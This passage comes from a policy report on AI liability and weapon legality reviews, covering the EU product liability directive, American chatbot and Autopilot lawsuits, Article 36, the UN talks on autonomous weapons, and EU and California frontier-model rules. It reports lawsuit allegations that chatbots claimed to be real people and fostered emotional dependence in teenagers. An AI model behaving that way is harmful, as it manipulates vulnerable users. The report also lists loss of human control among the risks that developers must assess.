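The requirement must also be mandatory and address the danger that caused the harm. Breaking a voluntary standard doesn't trigger the presumption, and someone whose mower caught fire can't rely on a rule about its blades. But the requirement needn't be a numerical limit. One example in the preamble is a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. An injured person could prove that the logging was missing without knowing how the product works inside.

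American law similarly treats a product that violates an applicable safety regulation as defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses.

A presumption can change what a builder does even if nobody ever uses it in court. In the earlier example of a $40 million check, a builder with ample assets ran it only if its chance of having to pay, q, was above 0.5. Suppose people notice 80% of harms and trace 80% of those to the builder. If victims win half their cases, q is 0.32 and the builder skips the check. If a presumption raises their success rate to 80%, q rises to 0.51 and the builder runs the check.

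Where no specific requirement exists, victims of AI systems can still use the last row of the table. The preamble says they don't need to explain how the system works or how its workings make the case hard to prove. But they still have to show that a defect is likely, so someone has to decide how safe the system should have been.

Courts may also disagree about what "excessively difficult" means. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, which may conflict with the directive. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

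### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The directive keeps the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, but makes it harder to use for software. Under the old directive, the defence depended on what people knew when the product went on sale, while under the new one it also depends on what they learn while the manufacturer still controls the product. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers may never give up control. If, two years after release, researchers published a way to detect a dangerous flaw, the company probably couldn't use the defence for harm the flaw caused after that.

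A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was its own update or its failure to supply a necessary safety update. This gives developers a reason to keep testing after release.

It's less clear how the defence applies to AI models that behave in ways nobody predicted. A developer could argue that no existing test would have revealed a particular behaviour. The victim could reply that everybody knew such models sometimes behave unexpectedly, and that the preamble makes manufacturers liable for this. Courts will have to choose between these arguments, and the answer may also depend on the country, since Finland doesn't allow the defence and Germany allows it except for genetically engineered products.

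### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article for small software businesses.

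In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. The old rules also still apply to products already on the market. But a large enough update, or enough learning by an AI system, can count as a "substantial modification", and the preamble treats the modified product as essentially new.

The directive doesn't make everyone who uses AI liable. If a bank relies on another company's model to reject a loan application, the bank isn't the model's manufacturer, and the lost loan isn't a type of damage the directive covers. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for people who sue over somebody's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a breach of a legal duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. The proposal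 also would have helped victims most where the law set out specific duties.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's ordinary law.

### Three American lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a fictional character on Character.AI, a chatbot service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, his mother alleged that the app was defective because, among other things, it didn't check users' ages and its characters claimed to be real people.

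In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The EU draws much the same distinction between software and information. Rulings at this stage assume that the allegations are true, so this one didn't decide whether the app was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard how the company had tested its characters on children.

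Character.AI announced new protections for minors when the lawsuit was filed in October 2024. In November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. It cited news reports and questions from regulators, so the lawsuit was at most one of several reasons.

*Raine v. OpenAI* includes more specific allegations about testing. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August. They alleged that the design of GPT-4o, the model he used, encouraged emotional dependence, and that the system didn't end the conversations even though OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. They also alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing into a week to release the model before a competitor's.

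OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025. It argued that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. But on the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Tests that use only single questions would miss this problem. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the filing.

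A jury reached a verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a junction, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective because drivers could use it on roads it wasn't suited to and it did too little to make sure they were watching.

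In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one third responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The case also shows why access to evidence matters. Tesla had said it couldn't find important data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. The data showed how Autopilot behaved on the day, rather than how Tesla had tested it.

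In December 2023, after an investigation by the federal safety regulator, Tesla strengthened Autopilot's warnings to drivers in a recall of about two million cars in the United States. The recall came more than four years after the crash but before the verdict.

In all three cases, the company made these changes after someone had died. The changes may have protected later users, and other developers may have learned from the lawsuits before their own products hurt anyone. But the cases provide little evidence that the prospect of liability made these companies test more before release.

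### Proposals in Congress and the states

Two bills in the US Senate would change liability for AI in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI tools for professionals such as doctors, if the developers published specified information about their models. Either bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it when the current term ends in early January 2027.

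California has gone further. Since January 2026, a company there can't defend itself by arguing that its AI system acted autonomously. Another California law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. A parent would find it much easier to prove that a company had no protocol than that a chatbot's personality was defective. But a company might adopt a protocol that does very little.

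### When the builder can't pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company said that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its lack of cash. In its public statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said the platform would close if nobody made a suitable bid.

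In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The award against Tesla was more than seven times as large. Injured users might recover more or less than the bid, because the company might have insurance or other assets, and other creditors also have claims. Victims may also be able to sue a richer company. The judge in *Garcia* let claims continue against Google, which had close ties to Character.AI.

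Even so, a company with only $32 million to lose has a weak incentive to prevent a very large harm. If a check cut the risk of such a harm by four percentage points, as in the earlier example, running it would reduce the company's expected losses by at most $1.3 million. Character.AI was once worth far more than $32 million, but a start-up may never be worth that much.

### Harms that liability reaches poorly

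Product liability deals poorly with small harms to many people, even when the builder is rich. If an AI model's bad financial advice costs a million people €20 each, few of them will sue alone. They also can't use the EU directive, which excludes purely financial losses, and discrimination and privacy breaches that cause no other damage. The directive compensates only individuals, so a company that an AI agent hacked would have to rely on other laws. It does help with small claims for damaged property, because it abolishes a €500 deduction, as Januschewsky points out.

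Time limits restrict claims for harms that develop slowly. An injured person has three years to sue after learning about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and normally loses the right to compensation ten years after the product went on sale. The ten-year limit is extended to 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

AI systems often pass through several companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which one company develops a model, another adapts it and a third puts it to use. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, and the company that knows its purpose may not know those weaknesses. Some dangers appear only when the parts are combined. The paper, which Microsoft helped to fund, is about regulation rather than liability, but the same division of knowledge makes it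 hard for a victim to find out who caused the harm.

The directive deals with much of this problem for the victim. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them, and the companies can argue about their shares afterwards. A company that substantially modifies somebody else's product and puts it on the market becomes liable as a manufacturer. But these rules don't specify which company should test the finished system, so each may hope another has done it, as builders and inspectors did in New Zealand.

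A catastrophe could exceed the assets of every company in the chain. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. The EU directive doesn't allow countries to cap a manufacturer's liability, but a manufacturer that goes bankrupt pays only what its assets cover.

### Insurance and punitive damages for near misses

One response is to require AI developers to buy insurance. Shavell's work suggests that an insurer that can observe a developer's precautions has reason to charge careful developers less. It could also refuse to cover a model that nobody had tested. But insurers also lack a record of AI accidents and an agreed test for models. In 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A law requiring insurance might therefore keep some developers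 off the market.

American nuclear insurance is one model for covering larger accidents. Each operator must buy private insurance and, after a major accident at any plant, contribute to a shared fund. This gives operators a reason to care about safety at each other's plants. But the scheme covers only about $16 billion in total, a thousandth of the estimated cost of covid-19. The EU directive doesn't require insurance, though the Commission must report by December 2030 on whether it is available.

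As another remedy, law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had money.

Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm after release, and the developer has $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $1 million of it, because it can't pay more than it has. Suppose the flaw also has a one in five chance of causing a small accident first. If a court would add $5 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the developer expects to lose another $1 billion, so it has about the right incentive to look for the flaw.

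If the chance of a small accident were only one in twenty, the court would have to add $20 billion, twice what the developer has. The court would also need to know roughly how likely the catastrophe was, which testing can't establish. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court limits how far they can exceed the compensation, so Weil's proposal would require changes in the law. It also depends on a small accident happening first, because otherwise the developer would have paid nothing before the catastrophe and couldn't pay for it afterwards.

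## Does the duty to review weapons for legality make states check them?

Victims can rarely sue a state over a badly designed weapon, so the law of war relies on states to check their own weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon "to determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. The timing is much better than in product liability, because a state that finds a problem during development can change the design before the weapon hurts anyone.

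Article 36 is one sentence long and doesn't set a method, a standard of evidence or any qualifications for the reviewer. States don't have to publish their reviews or show them to an outside body, and the article sets no penalty for skipping one. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, adds that the drafters left key terms undefined, so states and scholars disagree about what the duty covers. Article 36 works a bit like a management-based rule, since each state assesses its own weapons in its own way, but no regulator can ask to see the assessment.

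### What a review involves

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a guide to these reviews in 2006. It binds nobody, but Buchan draws on it throughout. Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that chooses its own targets. A review would go roughly like this:

1. The reviewers decide whether Article 36 applies. It covers "means" and "methods" of warfare as well as weapons, but this vehicle is plainly a new weapon.
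2. They collect technical specifications, test results, computer models and studies of the weapon's effects on health and the environment. The ministry can't rely on the manufacturer's opinion that the vehicle is lawful, or on a review by another state.
3. They look for a rule against this type of weapon, such as the treaty ban on blinding lasers.
4. If they find none, they apply the general rules. For example, a weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering, and its users must be able to direct it at military targets.
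5. They approve the vehicle, reject it, or approve it with conditions that go into the army's operating procedures.

Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Buchan's example is an autonomous incendiary weapon. Using it against people could break the rule on unnecessary suffering, so a reviewer should allow it only against structures and vehicles with nobody in or near them.

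Article 36 doesn't require a committee, so a single official can do the review, as can a commander in the field with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a commander could properly review a complicated AI system, because the technical experts would be elsewhere.

A state that decides a system isn't a weapon may never review it. In its war with Hamas, Israel used an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected fighters and another, Gospel, to pick out buildings. Human analysts checked the suggestions and officers made the final decisions. Buchan argues that both systems are still means of warfare that need a review, because they inform targeting. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Under that policy, software that recommends targets might go unreviewed unless the reviewers considered it an integral part of a weapon.

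### How many states do it

Article 36 binds more than 170 states, but "[f]ewer than 20 countries worldwide are known to conduct legal reviews". That count dates from 2019, though Buchan still quoted it in 2026. Some other states may review weapons without disclosing it, and a few have become more open since 2019, including Australia, which published a guide to its reviews in 2024. Even so, Buchan concludes that many parties to the treaty probably don't meet their obligation.

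Most of these states don't design weapons, but nearly all of them buy weapons, and Article 36 applies to buyers too.

The United States and Israel review weapons, although neither is a party to the treaty. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects a custom binding on all states. If the 2019 count includes both countries, even fewer states are both bound by Article 36 and known to obey it. Ukraine's delegate likewise saw "no straightforward connection" between joining the treaty and reviewing weapons, according to the transcript of a UN meeting in September 2026 (*Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

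The legal duty therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason states conduct reviews, though it may have encouraged some of them. States also have practical reasons, since a review can protect a government from responsibility for breaking the law and its soldiers from prosecution. Some states also consider how the law is likely to change. Buchan thinks this is almost certainly a way to save money, since a weapon that treaties may soon ban isn't worth developing. These reasons are strongest for states that develop expensive weapons and employ many military lawyers.

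### Why outsiders can't judge the reviews

States usually keep their reviews secret for reasons of national security. When a state adopts a new weapon, outsiders can't tell how thoroughly its reviewers examined it. Published procedures help a little, but they only describe what reviewers are supposed to do. Buchan notes that the secrecy has led to doubts about whether some states review their weapons rigorously, or at all.

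What happens in a war doesn't settle whether states check their weapons either. If a missile hits a hospital, the design may be at fault, but a commander may also have chosen the wrong target or ignored a condition that the reviewers set. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the review. And if a review led engineers to drop a dangerous design, the public would probably never hear of the design.

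That makes it very hard to show that reviews constrain builders in this report's sense. Buchan's examples of reviewers restricting a weapon's use mostly describe what a reviewer could or should do. They show that a good review could change a weapon or how an army uses it, but not how often this happens.

France has recommended that states exchange information about their review procedures, and six countries, including the United States and Britain, proposed a set of good practices in 2022. Sharing methods could help a state that wants to do better, but it wouldn't expose a state with no interest in improving.

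### A weapon that mistakes 1% of civilians for fighters

Suppose that the vehicle's software correctly marks 95% of the fighters it sees, but also marks 1% of civilians as fighters. The table shows what would happen in three places. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Place | Fighters present | Civilians present | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Civilians as a share of everyone marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
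| Front line | 900 | 100 | 855 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Village | 100 | 900 | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| City district | 100 | 99,900 | 95 | 999 | 91% |

The software is equally accurate in all three places, but most of the people it marks in the city are civilians, because there are so many civilians there whom it can misidentify.

International humanitarian law doesn't set a pass mark for any of these columns. Attackers must direct attacks at fighters and military objects, do everything feasible to verify their targets, and treat a person as a civilian if in doubt. A reviewer would presumably forbid this vehicle to choose its own targets in the city, but might well allow it to do so on the front line. The village is a much harder case. Some lawyers might accept nine mistakes in 104 if soldiers would make more, but someone would have to measure how often soldiers make such mistakes. Others might think the vehicle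 should never fire there without a person confirming the target.

A limit on the software's error rate wouldn't solve this problem. Even if the software marked only 0.1% of civilians, half of the people it marked in the city would be civilians. On the front line, a version that marked 10% of civilians would do better, because civilians would make up only about 1% of the people it marked. A sensible limit would have to apply to the share of marked people who are civilians (the last column), which depends on how many civilians are around and can change within hours as people flee or come home.

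Reviewers can deal with this by attaching conditions. In a similar example of Buchan's, tests show that an armed vehicle distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does far worse at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only where it works. This is better than a single yes or no for every situation, but it leaves part of the check to a commander on the battlefield, who has to judge whether the conditions hold.

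### Why the 1% may be wrong

Engineers can work out how far a shell will throw its fragments, and the next shell of the same type will behave in much the same way. Software that learned to recognise fighters from examples is harder to predict, because nobody wrote down the rule it follows. Buchan describes four difficulties, each a reason to distrust the 1% figure.

Developers often can't explain why a neural network reaches a particular result. Buchan warns that a good test record may then be "more luck than judgement". For example, if most fighters in the test images stood beside trucks, software that had learned to look for trucks would score well, but it could mistake a family beside a truck for fighters.

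The training data may also be incomplete, artificial or biased. Software trained on pictures of one country in summer may do badly in another country in winter, when people wear heavy coats. Testing the software where it will be used would reveal this, but an army often doesn't know where its next war will be. Even if it does, it can't easily collect a fair sample of the people there beforehand.

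Some systems continue to learn after testing, so the software in use may differ from the version the reviewers approved. This is the easiest of the four difficulties to avoid, because an army can switch off learning during missions. But engineers will still want to update the software between missions. Buchan thinks a modified weapon needs a new review only if the change is material. Making a drone lighter so that it uses less fuel doesn't require one, but modifying a program that defends a state's own networks so that it can attack an enemy's does. Retraining is harder to classify, because a small change in the data can alter behaviour that the engineers didn't intend to change. The state may have to test the new version to find out whether it needs a review. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives, which avoids this problem but costs more.

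Finally, an enemy can interfere. Hackers might reprogram a weapon to attack civilians, or someone might alter a school bus's appearance so that the software classifies it as a military transport. An attacker who searches for cases where the software fails will find far more of them than random testing would suggest.

Buchan concludes that technical experts should have to satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may have to restrict it to defence or stable surroundings, or require direct human control at all times. If those restrictions aren't enough, the state can't use the weapon. This would put the burden of proof on the builder. But the reviewers may be officials of the ministry that wants the weapon, and Article 36 doesn't give anyone else the power to insist on that proof.

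### An American rule with checks attached

The Pentagon has added its own checks for autonomous weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires testing and senior approval as well as a legal review.

| Decision | Article 36 | Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) |
|---|---|---|
| What to find out | Whether using the weapon would be unlawful | Also whether it works as intended in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts |
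| Threshold | No number | No number, but builders must minimise the probability and consequences of failures |
| Method | Blank | Verification of hardware and software, realistic testing, and new tests after changes |
| Who checks | The state | Testers and lawyers, then senior officials before development and again before fielding |
| What follows from failure | Blank | No approval |

The directive fills in much more of the table. It also requires approval before formal development, so a builder has to think about testing while designing the weapon. A good legal argument isn't enough if the weapon doesn't work.

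But the threshold is still a matter of judgement, so the directive wouldn't settle whether officials should approve the vehicle for use in the village. It also exempts some weapons from senior review, including certain systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks under human supervision. When there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the legal one. The remaining requirement is then close to the bare duty in Article 36.

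A directive is also easier to change than a treaty, because the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking other countries. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes, which lets legislators object, but the public still can't see how strictly officials apply the directive to a particular weapon.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "any lawful use"

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Under such a contract, the law is the only limit on how the Pentagon may use a model. Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon was already using, refused to give up two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

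In a public statement in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced models weren't reliable enough to run them. He didn't argue that the weapons were illegal. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but that the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He also said it wouldn't let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The lawsuits concern that designation, so courts can decide them without settling how reliable a model has to be before it can control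 a weapon.

Both sides accepted that the law applied, but they still disagreed because it doesn't set a required level of reliability. Anthropic wanted, at least for now, to judge whether its own product was reliable enough, while the Pentagon wanted to make that judgement under its own procedures. Anthropic's position was reasonable because a developer knows more about how its model fails. The Pentagon's was too, because an army can't easily plan operations around a supplier's veto, and elected governments rather than companies are supposed to decide how to defend a country.

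The dispute is an imperfect test of how a legality rule works on its own, because the Pentagon also had Directive 3000.09. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February and published part of the contract. The contract permits use for all lawful purposes, but it also cites the January 2023 version of the directive and its requirement for rigorous verification and testing. OpenAI said that use of its models would have to meet those standards even if the policy changed later. Citing a dated version is a simple way to add a check to a legality rule, though the Pentagon still does the checking under this contract.

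### "Prohibited", "should" and "must" at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on the possible contents of a new agreement. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used noticeably different verbs for different duties. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

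| Subject | Wording |
|---|---|
| Using a weapon that can't comply with humanitarian law | "prohibited" |
| Using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires | "prohibited" |
| Manufacturing a weapon that can't comply | States "shall refrain" |
| Reviewing a weapon's legality | States "should" |
| Testing it, including in realistic simulations | States "should" |
| Having a way to investigate possible violations afterwards | States "must" |

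The draft therefore required the outcomes and the investigation, but only recommended the checks that come before any harm. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants objected in January that states should treat reviews, testing and training as obligations. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued that a binding treaty should legally require all the measures for preventing harm.

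The word "should" in the draft didn't release the parties to Additional Protocol I from the legal reviews Article 36 requires, because the draft asked states to do these things "in addition to their legal obligations". The word mattered more for countries outside that treaty, and for testing, which Article 36 doesn't mention.

The second prohibition in the table also comes close to requiring a test, because a state that has never tested a weapon can't honestly claim to anticipate its effects. But the state can still make that claim, and the draft didn't specify what evidence would support it or allow anyone else to examine the evidence.

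The chair circulated a new version in June 2026 and a draft report in July, according to a document list from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). By the group's last session, which began on 31 August, the paragraph on legal reviews used the word "must", but it required states to conduct reviews "in accordance with their legal obligations under international law". It therefore wouldn't necessarily create a duty to review weapons for a state that didn't already have one.

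Türkiye, which isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, said this explicitly on the final day. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate accepted "must" on the understanding that each state reviews weapons according to its own obligations. Türkiye also insisted that the report should not require anyone to share source code or training data. An outside inspector would struggle to check a learned targeting system without them. Ukraine's delegate was more hopeful about "must" and thought the paragraph could help make reviews a general standard, even for states outside the treaty.

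Much of the debate that week was about how to specify the details that had been left open. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted tests to include "realistic" simulations, while Britain suggested requiring simulations only "when necessary", because other methods might be enough. Delegates also disagreed about whether a weapon should need a new review after a "substantial" change or a "material" one. Britain preferred "material" because reviewers already use the term.

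The hardest argument was about whether weapons should be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Singapore's delegate said several countries were still asking how predictable and reliable the text required weapons to be. Australia and others proposed adding "adequately" or "sufficiently", which would have made the wording easier to accept without helping anyone check compliance. A delegate from Utrecht University more concretely suggested that states keep operational logs so that they could reconstruct what a weapon had done. An inspector could check whether those logs exist without first having to agree on what makes a weapon explainable.

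The group adopted its report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening it. The final text dropped all four disputed terms and the references to design and development. Dropping those references matters for builders because the December draft had required states to take its prohibitions into account while designing a weapon.

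The loss of the four terms may be less serious. The Utrecht delegate had argued that other paragraphs already covered most of their substance. For instance, a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate amounts to requiring predictability. The chair later told governments that the agreed measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its likely effects. This requirement is still an outcome rule, and the report let states decide how to show that they had met it.

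The report's definition of the weapons it covers may be more useful. The chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected versions based on the system's purpose or main function. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the definition by describing a weapon as a tool for human operators if it can also attack without them.

### Is existing law enough?

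Russia thinks the duty to review weapons does make states check them. At a September meeting to prepare the treaty's next review conference, the Russian delegate argued that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that nobody had made a convincing case for new restrictions. The delegate added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The transcript is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States favoured voluntary norms over new treaty prohibitions, Jurist reports.

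This argument has some merit. The law already forbids attacks on civilians, whether a person or a machine chooses the target, and the United States and Israel review weapons without a treaty requiring it. A weapon that made fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers could save lives. But most parties to Article 36 are not known to have done any reviews. Existing law may be enough to make the weapon in the village unlawful, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks whether it is.

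States that want a binding treaty reply that the existing rules weren't written for machines that choose targets. Austria's delegate told the same September meeting that governments need legal clarity, because differing national interpretations could undermine the law. Austria also warned that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate wouldn't settle anything.

A new treaty could still repeat the weakness of Article 36 if it required more outcomes without prescribing any checks. The ICRC's August 2026 working paper, summarised in ICRC (2026), instead recommends banning autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people directly, and limiting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would work more like a prescriptive rule, because the vehicle in the earlier example would be illegal everywhere and nobody would have to decide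 whether nine mistakes in the village were too many.

The rule would also ban that vehicle on the front line, where it marked 855 fighters and one civilian. Supporters may accept this because they think no machine should decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Compliance with the ban would be easier to check than an error rate, but still not easy, because a software update might turn a weapon that targets tanks into one that targets people.

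The review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. A majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but under the consensus rule any of the treaty's 128 parties could block it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the proposal was still to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

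The experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 trying to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that states hadn't agreed to negotiate binding rules. For now, any international duty a state has to check the autonomous weapons it builds is unchanged.

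## What do general-purpose AI laws require developers to check?

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers of the most capable AI models to plan, document and report a great deal. But they mostly let developers decide how much danger from a model is acceptable and how to assess it. Unlike the treaty duty to review weapons, which is one sentence long, the EU's duties come with a code of practice whose safety chapter runs to more than 35 pages.

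The laws use numerical thresholds to define whom they cover. The EU presumes that a model belongs to the most capable group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows SB 53.

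| Decision | EU: Article 55 and the code of practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Systemic risk, judged largely by what the model is capable of | Risk of a catastrophe, which California defines as over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Threshold | The developer sets it in advance | The developer sets it |
| Method | The developer chooses, but its tests must be "state-of-the-art" | The developer chooses and publishes a description |
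| Who tests | The developer and usually outside evaluators; the Commission can also test | The developer, which must describe how it uses outside assessors |
| What follows from failure | The developer must hold back or fix the model; the Commission can fine it or order a recall | Fines of up to $1 million per violation (up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York) |

California's figures define which disasters count, but they don't set a limit on how likely a released model may be to cause one, such as one in a thousand or one in a million.

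### The status of the EU code

Until a harmonised standard exists, developers may use a code of practice to show that they comply (*Article 55*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and anyone who follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers. The code has less legal force. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

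Developers don't have to sign the code, and Meta declined to in July 2025. But Article 55 still binds companies that don't sign, and they have to convince the Commission that they comply in some other way.

### One risk from start to finish

The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of human control over a model, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table shows how the code's process applies to the risk of a model helping with biological weapons.

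| Step | What the code fixes | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | This risk must be on the list | The scenarios, and how many to consider |
| Evaluate | State-of-the-art tests, including some open-ended ones | The tests |
| Estimate | Both probability and severity | Whether to use numbers or words such as "moderate" |
| Set limits | Measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model hasn't reached, plus a safety margin | Where the levels lie, and how wide the margin is |
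| Mitigate | Safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them | Which safeguards, and how strong is strong enough |
| Get outside evaluation | Independent evaluators, with two exemptions | The evaluators |
| Report | All relevant test results and a justification for release | The argument that the risk is acceptable |

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. It could give two groups of people with no laboratory training a harmless task that needs similar skills. One group would use the model and the other only a search engine, and the company would compare how many in each group succeed. The code lists this kind of experiment, a "human uplift study", as one option among several, so another company could use a written quiz if it could defend the quiz as state of the art.

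The company then compares the result with risk levels it defined earlier, which the code calls tiers. If it had decided that extra safeguards are necessary once 20% of amateurs succeed, this model needs them. A competitor that had set its threshold at 50% could release the same model without them. Both companies would have to justify their thresholds, but the code doesn't specify one.

The code requires companies to set their limits in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this critical because it stops a company from relaxing its limits just before a release. A company can still revise them at other times, but it must record how and why, and give the new version to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that oversees these models) within five business days.

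The safety margin can matter as much as the tier. If a test of only 40 people measures a success rate of 25%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 40%. A company with a tier at 30% would pass if it looked only at the measured rate, but not if it allowed for this uncertainty. It could narrow the range to about five percentage points either way by recruiting nearly 300 people. The code requires an "appropriate" margin to account for errors like this and for the possibility that testers failed to bring out everything the model can do, but the company decides how many percentage points the margin should be.

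If the risk is too high, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. It could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter the model's inputs and outputs, or limit access to people it has vetted. It must then assess the model again. This is the strongest part of the process because the release is supposed to depend on the assessment. But the company makes that decision itself, using its own tests and risk tiers.

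Outside evaluators provide some check on this. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can do without them only if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Samwald and colleagues also allow companies to use most models that were on the market before July 2025 as the safe comparison, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable. Such models may never have gone through this process. This sensibly spares developers of weaker models from repeating work, but it treats the lack of known problems as evidence of safety.

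After release, the company normally has to give some independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it usually can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This partly counters the company's incentive not to look for dangers, which came up in the discussion of product liability, because outsiders can find them instead.

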